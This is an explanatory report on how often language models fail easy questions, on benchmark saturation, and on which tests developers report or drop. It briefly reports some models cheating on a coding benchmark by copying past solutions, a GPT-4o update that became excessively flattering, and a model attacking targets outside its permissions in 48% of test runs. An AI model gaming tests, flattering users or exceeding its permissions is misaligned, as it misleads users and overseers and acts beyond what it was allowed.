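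The low average failure rates make the models look more reliable than they would be in use, for three reasons. The researchers only read questions that some model had missed, so if every model agreed with a wrong answer key, they would have counted a shared mistake as a success. The questions had also been public for years, so models may have seen some of them in training. Finally, cleaning removes unclear questions, which real users often ask.

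The samples are also too small to establish very high reliability. Most models made no mistakes on 150 single-step arithmetic problems, but a model with a true error rate of 2% would get all 150 right about one time in 20. Vendrow and colleagues compare their aim with conventional software, where engineers may promise that a system will run 99.999% of the time. To be 95% confident that a model gets at least 99.999% of its answers right, a tester would need about 300,000 correct answers in a row.

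### Difficulty as people judge it

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues asked people to rate the difficulty of items from several kinds of task, including addition and anagrams. They compared these ratings with the answers of successive models, up to GPT-4. The newer models got more right overall but still made errors at every level of difficulty, including the lowest. They were also more likely than older models to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

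Another 2024 study, by Zhe Yang and colleagues, tested more directly whether models that solve hard items also solve easier ones. Their test, ConsisEval, uses pairs of questions in which solving the harder one requires everything needed for the easier one. When GPT-4 solved the harder question of a pair, it had about a 92% chance of also solving the easier one. A failure rate of about 8% is high for questions that are strictly easier than ones the model can do. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and the rate may be quite different for current models.

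### Questions aimed at known weaknesses

Most of the well-known failures come from questions that people wrote or kept because models do badly on them. In early 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that a car wash was 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

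Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes a larger trial by Opper, a company that provides access to many AI models. Each of 53 models answered the question ten times. Five were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and 15 were right only some of the time. Of the 530 answers, 106 were right. The five perfect scores don't establish reliability, because a model that fails up to about a quarter of the time could plausibly get ten out of ten.

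In a preliminary round with one attempt per model, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. This counted as correct. In the ten later attempts, Sonar made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

The trial also put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said to drive. That beat 46 of the 53 models, but it makes it hard to call the question trivial. Since there were only two possible answers, if everyone who read the question properly got it right and everyone else answered at random, 57% of people must have answered at random. Some probably did, but it seems likely that many others read the question and chose walking.

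Results also depend heavily on the wording and on the rest of the prompt. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven open-weight models favoured each answer under six phrasings of the question. Six models preferred walking under every phrasing. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, always preferred driving, but in Opper's trial it said to drive in only one of ten attempts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when its instructions made it reason in set steps. When the researchers put those steps inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product uses, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

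Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark of 1,145 questions around the same kind of mistake. Each question asks for a plan or calculation that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes distracting numbers. AI models wrote most of the questions, and a strong model then tried to answer them. If that model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the question to make it less obvious.

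Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. An answer counted as a failure if the model pointed out the problem but completed the plan anyway, although a user who read the warning might not be misled. GPT-5.5 gave such answers to 21.7% of the questions. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show the effect of the rewriting. It got the original car wash question right ten times out of ten but avoided only 44.5% of these traps.

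In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 97 well-known hard puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving it takes some mathematics. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

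| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

All ten models tested did worse on the easy versions. The newer ones had smaller gaps, but even o3 lost 13 points.

On *BrainBench*, the set of 100 commonsense questions, the best of the eight models mostly failed the same questions repeatedly. That model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered correctly 80.3% of the time and was right on every run for 74% of the questions. *BrainBench* reports ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers per model implies three. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over the questions, the model would have been right on all three runs for only about 52% of them. On the 26 questions that it didn't always get right, it was right about a quarter of the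 time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, averaging 74.3% but getting only 58% of the questions right on every run.

SimpleBench has over 200 trick questions about everyday situations, each with six possible answers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, its makers designed it to be hard for the models of the time but fairly easy for people. Models now score almost as well as people. In November 2026, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* listed Claude Fable at 81.9% and people at 83.7%. The human figure comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions, so a difference of under two points is too small to be meaningful. People also got about one question in six wrong, which is a lot for a test of simple reasoning.

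The widest gap is on ActiveVision, the visual test on which people averaged 96%. *An Exam for Active Observers* reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest, solving nine of 85 items, and that Claude Fable 5 solved three. The models counted too few objects in crowded pictures, and when they had to follow a line, they usually lost it within the first step or two. They did much better when they could write and run their own image-analysis code. Claude Fable 5 then solved 43 items, but it took about 14 minutes per item, while people needed about half a minute. These results are from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

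### From a trap to a failure rate in use

One clear question that a model repeatedly gets wrong is enough to prove that these failures exist, but the tests can't show how often users run into them. Like a benchmark score, a model's failure rate in use is a weighted sum, with each kind of request weighted by how common it is.

Suppose a model fails half of all questions like the car wash one. Those failures add 0.025 percentage points to its overall failure rate if one request in 2,000 is of that kind, and 2.5 points if one in 20 is. None of these benchmarks measures how common its questions are in use. Wu and colleagues say their benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often failures happen in everyday use. Their rewriting of the questions also makes the measured failure rate higher than it would be for ordinary questions of the same type.

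ActiveVision differs somewhat because it generated its pictures by a fixed procedure and didn't have to look for ones that models missed. The failure rate on it is therefore a fair estimate for pictures of that kind. A score of 10.6% could reasonably alarm someone who wants a model to trace wiring or compare medical scans, but it needn't worry someone who wants a model to summarise letters.

Whether a task counts as easy can also depend on its length. Malek and colleagues generated tasks that are simple at every step but can be made any length. The model o1 found which assignment of true and false values satisfied a short logical formula at least 98% of the time. For much longer formulas of the same type, it was right only 35% to 43% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Small chances of error at each step add up. People would also make slips on formulas that long, so they are poor examples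 of easy items.

### Whether newer models fail less

On most of these tests, newer models make fewer mistakes. An early version of the SimpleBench page listed OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, at 41.7%. The top score was 76.4% in November 2025 and 81.9% a year later. On *BrainBench*, GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Some of the improvement may come from developers training on the questions or similar ones, since a puzzle as famous as the car wash question soon becomes easy to prepare for.

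Over the same period, developers' main benchmarks became much harder. If hard benchmarks made models worse at simple questions overall, these scores should have fallen, but they rose. Hard benchmarks could still have slowed the improvement, and nobody can observe how the same models would have done if the popular benchmarks had stayed easy.

The results on consistency are less encouraging. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks from *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 because an earlier review had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably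 over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

Their overall reliability score measures whether an agent gets the right answer every time, but also whether it takes the same steps and uses similar resources on each run, copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults, and can identify when it is likely to be wrong. An agent could lose points for reaching the correct answer by a different route each time.

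The measure closest to the one that matters here is outcome consistency. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²,

and the researchers average this over all tasks. The formula gives full marks for always failing as well as for always succeeding. The table compares it with pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed.

| Success rate on the task | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
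|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 97% | 0.88 | 86% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% |

Outcome consistency can fall even when a model improves. Suppose an old model always solves 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 60, so its outcome consistency is a perfect 1. A new model always solves the same 40, solves another 50 80% of the time, and always fails the last ten. Its outcome consistency is only 0.68, but its average pass^5 is 56%, up from the old model's 40%, and it is no less reliable on any task.

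Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to keep reliability independent of ability, and a user may prefer an agent that fails predictably. But models may have made progress towards getting things right every time even if their consistency scores are flat. The design may also help explain their finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, since smaller models might just fail the same tasks every time. The researchers also suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task.

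Neither of their benchmarks is made up of easy items, though GAIA has a level of simple lookups. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, comes closer to measuring failure on easy items because it sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025, METR reported that the best models of the time succeeded on nearly all tasks that take a person less than four minutes. It also estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate drops to 80% on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes and to 50% on tasks that take about an hour. Newer models can do far longer tasks, but even an 80% success rate is much too low a standard for easy items, where the difference between 97% and 99.9% matters.

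### What causes the failures

Models fail many of the easy puzzles because they remember similar text. Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of their easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52%, and o1 from 50% to 59%. On about a fifth of the full set of easy puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with nearly the same solution as the original puzzle. But memory can't be the whole explanation, since o1 scored 77% on the original puzzles that the easy ones were based on, much higher than its 59% on the rewritten easy ones.

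The car wash mistake seems to come from a more general habit of deciding whether to walk based on distance. *The Model Says Walk* varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop, where walking a short way makes sense. The models' preference for walking fell along a similar curve in both cases as the distance grew, but the car wash curve was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. So the models gave some weight to the need to bring the car, but they treated it as one consideration among others when it alone should have decided the answer.

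That fits with a finding by Wu and colleagues. When a model had noticed a problem but carried on with the task, they asked it about the problem again without the misleading request. It usually showed that it knew the relevant fact, so it had failed to apply what it knew. Such failures are close to what people who worry about neglected easy questions have in mind, because a developer could probably fix much of the problem with attention and suitable training examples.

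More reasoning helps with only some failures. On *BrainBench*, extended thinking raised accuracy by about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It helped both models recognise hints and sarcasm, but GPT-5.4 got worse at questions about everyday physics. Each category has only five questions, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no time to reason and 10.6% with the most time, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per item.

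Poor wording is less likely to explain failures on the better tests. Vendrow and colleagues checked by hand every failure they reported. On *BrainBench*, average accuracy fell by only 2.6 points when the questions were in Chinese, so the mistakes don't depend on a quirk of English. However, some questions that pass for clear are still awkwardly worded. In one GSM8K question that survived cleaning, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. Ten models subtracted the quarter twice and gave the same wrong answer, a mistake a careless person could easily make.

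Random word choice explains only some of the variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues set models to choose their most likely next word wherever a model allowed it, and results still varied. Small differences in how a provider's computers do the calculations can change an answer. For the largest models, repeated errors may matter more on easy material. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between runs. Larger models' errors tended to be more repeatable than smaller models' on easy tasks, but varied as much or more on hard ones.

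None of these studies varies a benchmark's mix of easy and hard items, so they can't show that hard benchmarks caused the failures. ActiveVision does support the weaker claim that popular benchmarks can miss such failures. It reports that leading models were close to the top score on two well-known image benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and CharXiv, but could barely follow a rope across a picture. However, there is no sign that earlier models could follow the rope and later ones lost the ability.

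## Saturated benchmarks and what developers report and replace

Researchers outside the companies that trained the models reported most of the published failures on easy items. The tests that companies report with a new model, and the ones they stop reporting, partly show what the companies pay attention to. They usually drop a test once it is saturated.

### A number for saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation by comparing the best model on a benchmark with the fifth best. If their scores, as fractions, are s₁ and s₅, and the benchmark has n items, then

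SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n},

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 if the five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to chance variation. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2% and the fifth-best model scored 98.2%. These scores give an SE of 0.034, an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher.

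They divide by √n where an ordinary standard error would divide by n, so that a few huge tests don't dominate the results. MATH-500 is therefore scored as if it had 22 problems. With the ordinary formula, its R would be 1.4 and its index 0.14, which they would class as low. When they switched every benchmark to the ordinary formula, the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore fairly reliable, but the number counted as saturated depends heavily on the formula.

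The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published from January 2022 to November 2025. They chose text-only tests with clear scoring and current leaderboards. Tests from the reports had to appear in at least five of them, and the researchers added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

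Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula lowers the index as a test grows. With identical scores, a test 16 times the size of MATH-500 would have an index of 0.71 instead of 0.92.

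Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation made no clear difference. Multiple-choice tests were about as saturated as tests with free answers, and tests built from templates were about as saturated as tests with more varied wording. Multilingual tests looked less saturated mainly because they were newer. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

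Akhtar and colleagues didn't record how hard each benchmark's items were, so their data can't show whether benchmarks with many easy items saturate sooner. They suggest that older benchmarks saturate because developers keep optimising for them, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this. The same pattern would appear if models were getting better at everything. They also found practically no correlation (0.05) between saturation and how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports. This is slight evidence against the idea that developers optimise for the benchmarks they report, but most of the 60 benchmarks studied were already popular with developers, so a link would be hard to detect.

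### Plateaus below a perfect score

The index does not account for how high the scores are. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 when the leading models scored about 79% on it. A plateau like that may mean that models share a weakness, but the questions can also cause it.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. If someone asks who won the cup without naming the sport or the year, no model can be sure of the intended answer. Adding these details raises the ceiling, but for some tasks, such as writing a good poem, readers would still disagree about the right output.

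Majumdar used Akhtar and colleagues' index to compare top scores on different kinds of tests. Top scores were nearly perfect on all the highly saturated mathematics tests. They levelled off well below full marks on most writing tests and on Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with ambiguous questions. This fits the theory, but comparing whole tests can't show whether scores were limited by ambiguity, bad answer keys or mistakes that all models make.

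Bad answer keys are common enough to matter, but estimates vary. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 (9%) of the 300 GSM8K questions they cleaned for their platinum benchmark. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of invalid GSM8K questions at 42%, but that is probably a misreading of the underlying chart, which shows "Precision@50". This normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that proved faulty.

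### From school sums to research problems

Developers have replaced saturated tests in mathematics and general knowledge with harder ones. The early scores for MATH and GPQA come from Akhtar and colleagues, who recorded them from the papers that introduced the tests.

| Test | Items | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (2021) | Grade-school word problems | About 55% (GPT-3, 2021) | 95% (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) |
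| MATH (2021) | School competition problems | 6.9% (GPT-2, 2021) | 99.2% on MATH-500 (o3, 2025) |
| AIME | Invitational contest problems | 12% on the 2024 exam (GPT-4o) | 94.6% on the 2025 exam (GPT-5) |
| FrontierMath (2024) | Up to research level | Under 2% (best model, November 2024) | 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| MMLU (2020) | School to professional knowledge | 44% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87% (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) |
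| GPQA (2023) | Graduate-level science | 38.8% (GPT-4, 2023) | 87.7% (Grok 4, 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | Expert questions | 8.0% (o1, January 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Benchmarks are saturating faster. MMLU lasted about four years as a headline test, while leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year, according to Stanford HAI. It also says that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

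Models reached the ceiling of GSM8K before that of MATH because GSM8K's problems were easier. The two benchmarks date from the same year, so age doesn't explain why GSM8K went out of use. In general knowledge, MMLU-Pro, a 2024 successor to MMLU, raised the number of answer choices from four to as many as ten. It also removed original questions that more than four of eight tested models answered correctly.

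Dropping GSM8K removes information about how often a leading model makes mistakes in school mathematics. It removes little information about whether the model can do school mathematics at all, since a model that solves research problems evidently can. If the error rate on school problems rose from 0.5% to 2%, users would see four times as many mistakes on them, and FrontierMath scores would probably not show the change.

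A test maker could also keep an old test and grade it more finely. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare answers from eight strong models on GSM8K, HumanEval and two other saturated tests in a knockout tournament. On one coding problem, it checked whether a function that should accept only integers rejects 3.0. The tournament rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 1.00 with rankings from comparing every pair of answers. But a language model also made those pairwise comparisons, and the rankings compare the quality of models' answers without measuring how often a model gets a simple problem wrong.

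### OpenAI and SWE-bench

The clearest example of why a developer drops a benchmark comes from coding, because OpenAI published its reasons. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of release announcements.

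On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

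| Finding | Share of the 138 audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests demand details the task never mentions | 35.5% |
| Hidden tests check for extra features nobody asked for | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 59.4% |

In one task, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation. That name appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

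About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If no model could pass these fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Some models passed tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and its reasoning on one included information memorized from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got its own model, one from Anthropic and one from Google to reproduce original fixes or task text, which suggests that all three had been trained on at least some of the material.

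These are good reasons to stop using the score to rank leading models, but weaker reasons to drop the easy part of the test. o3 failed to solve 138 tasks consistently, so it presumably solved the other 362 consistently, and a company could run those on every new model to check for lost abilities. A model that had seen the answers would look better than it is, but the company could still notice if a later model started failing the same tasks.

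OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of the old one. Top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% were unsolvable.

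If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% means the leading model passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

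Anthropic's reporting changed at about the same time. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. By November, Anthropic had replaced that test with FrontierCode 2.0 in its main results table for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1%.

### Release tables in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic's tables can be compared directly over a longer period. The main table for Claude 3, released in March 2024, had ten tests. Four consisted mostly of items that an educated adult would find easy: GSM8K, its multilingual version, MGSM, the grade-school science test ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag. MMLU, HumanEval, the reading test DROP, and the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard mixed easier and harder items. MATH and GPQA were hard.

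The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has 14 tests, none of which were on the 2024 list. The 14 include freelance projects, repairs to large software projects, protein design and Humanity's Last Exam. The row for OpenAI covers nine tests featured prominently in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The counts below are rough because some newer tests combine routine steps with long tasks.

| Release | Easy for most people | Mixed or unclear | Hard for most people |
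|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The easy test in OpenAI's row is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can work out without instructions. Its makers chose the games because models did poorly on them, and OpenAI reports a score of 99.9%. So a test that is easy for people can still appear in an announcement, but probably only while it separates a new model from older ones.

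Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the Claude 3 models, scored above 90% on all four easy tests and on none of the other six. In the 2026 table, no model reaches 90% on any test scored as a percentage, and every row leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The mix differs between companies. Anthropic's table gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score on only seven of the 14 tests, so the table is a poor guide to what Google values. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) names six tests from OpenAI's announcement, only two of which are in Anthropic's table. Each company also tends to report tests that suit it. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 leads on 13 of the 15 lines of scores in Anthropic's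 own table.

No row in the Fable 5.2 table is marked as requiring success on every attempt, as pass^k does. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's testing and risks, give more detailed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes many of its sections to dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That focus makes sense for a safety document, but a low risk of helping with an attack doesn't show how often a model misreads a bill.

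Part of the change reflects what the products are for, since hard tests suit a product meant for hard work. Anthropic describes Fable as a model for the hardest technical work and recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work and Astra for difficult projects. Still, Claude 3 Opus was also the top model of its day, and Anthropic's 2026 table reports results on the same hard tests for Opus 5.5 as for Fable.

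### Signs that developers aim at public scores

A company could report a test without training for it, so the tables alone don't show what developers optimise, but some technical reports also describe the training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had added material from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K to the model's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. This material consisted of practice problems, not the test questions. In an experiment described in its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta used the same two training sets near the end of training. The smallest model's score rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and by 6.4% on MATH, while the largest model hardly improved. Meta said it left such training sets out of the data for the final models so that the tests would stay informative.

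These reports are relevant to easy items because GSM8K is an easy test. While it was a headline result, at least one leading developer worked on grade-school mathematics using material made for that test. This is the best public evidence for the idea that including easy items in popular tests leads developers to work on them. It doesn't show that the work stopped once the tests were no longer popular.

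OpenAI also acknowledges that flawed evaluations can affect its research priorities and its judgements about safety. This implies that scores influence what its researchers work on, though OpenAI's statement covers internal tests as well as public ones.

The best-known dispute concerns Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper argued that a few large companies could try many versions and publish only the best result, and showed that training on Arena data improved scores on Arena-style tests. Stanford HAI notes that critics also accused Meta of tuning special variants for the leaderboard and possibly training on test data, which the company disputed.

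Choosing the highest-scoring variant of a model can raise its score even if training improves nothing. Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and that chance moves each one's rating by about ten points. The highest-rated one will score about 20 points too high on average, which is close to the 22-point gap between first and fourth place on Arena in March 2026.

However, Arena is weak evidence about hard tests because users write its questions and many are simple. A company that trains for Arena has a reason to handle everyday requests well, or at least in a way that voters like. Voters may prefer a friendly answer that is wrong to a blunt one that is right.

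Developers also make smaller choices about what to report after seeing the results. Anthropic reported Fable 5.2's FrontierCode score at the model's second-highest effort setting, which it labelled openly. According to Franzen, the highest setting had scored lower and cost much more. This is an ordinary example of how a published score can be the best of several attempts.

### Credit for guessing

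A benchmark's scoring rule can also reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, argues that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average if it guesses. Developers who train and select models by these scores will tend to get models that guess.

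OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the other model but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to score

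p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer costs nine points, so a model gains by answering only when it is more than 90% sure.

Their argument applies to tests of any difficulty, but guessing raises scores more on hard tests. Suppose a model can answer 95% of the questions on an easy test and 40% on a hard one without guessing, and 20% of its guesses on the rest are right. Guessing adds one point to its score on the easy test and 12 on the hard one. If developers move from easy tests to hard ones and keep the same marking, the reward for guessing grows. A model that learns to guess on hard questions might also guess when someone asks it a simple question that it can't answer, but experiments would be needed to show how far the habit spreads.

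### Rewards that don't appear in the tables

Users give developers another reason to care about easy items. People who ask for simple arithmetic or a short summary can often see when the answer is wrong, while few could spot a mistake in a research proof. Failures on easy items may therefore count for more in complaints and lost customers than in any benchmark. Stanford HAI expects reliability and cost to matter more in competition as the leading models' scores converge.

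Business customers also run their own tests. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra had the best results so far on Cognition's internal benchmark. An AI company whose model did well on public tests but kept failing a customer's routine jobs could lose the contract without any outsider seeing the customer's test results.

Developers sometimes build tests from failures they observe. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its permissions 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Attacking those targets is a failure of judgement rather than a wrong answer to an easy question, but the example shows that a company can pursue an improvement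 even when no public leaderboard measures it.

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become excessively flattering. In its account of what went wrong, the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

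User feedback clearly shaped that model, which is evidence that developers don't optimise only for public benchmarks. The feedback also made the model worse in a way that didn't show up in the ratings. Feedback may work better for easy questions with obvious right answers, but it will miss errors that users don't notice.

Private regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one could, would be the most direct protection. OpenAI says it tracks internal benchmarks with each release, and other large developers very likely do the same. They don't routinely publish which easy items those tests contain, how many times they run each item or how large a drop would stop a release. They also don't publish full records of which checkpoints they rejected and why. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that stopped reporting GSM8K also stopped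 running it.
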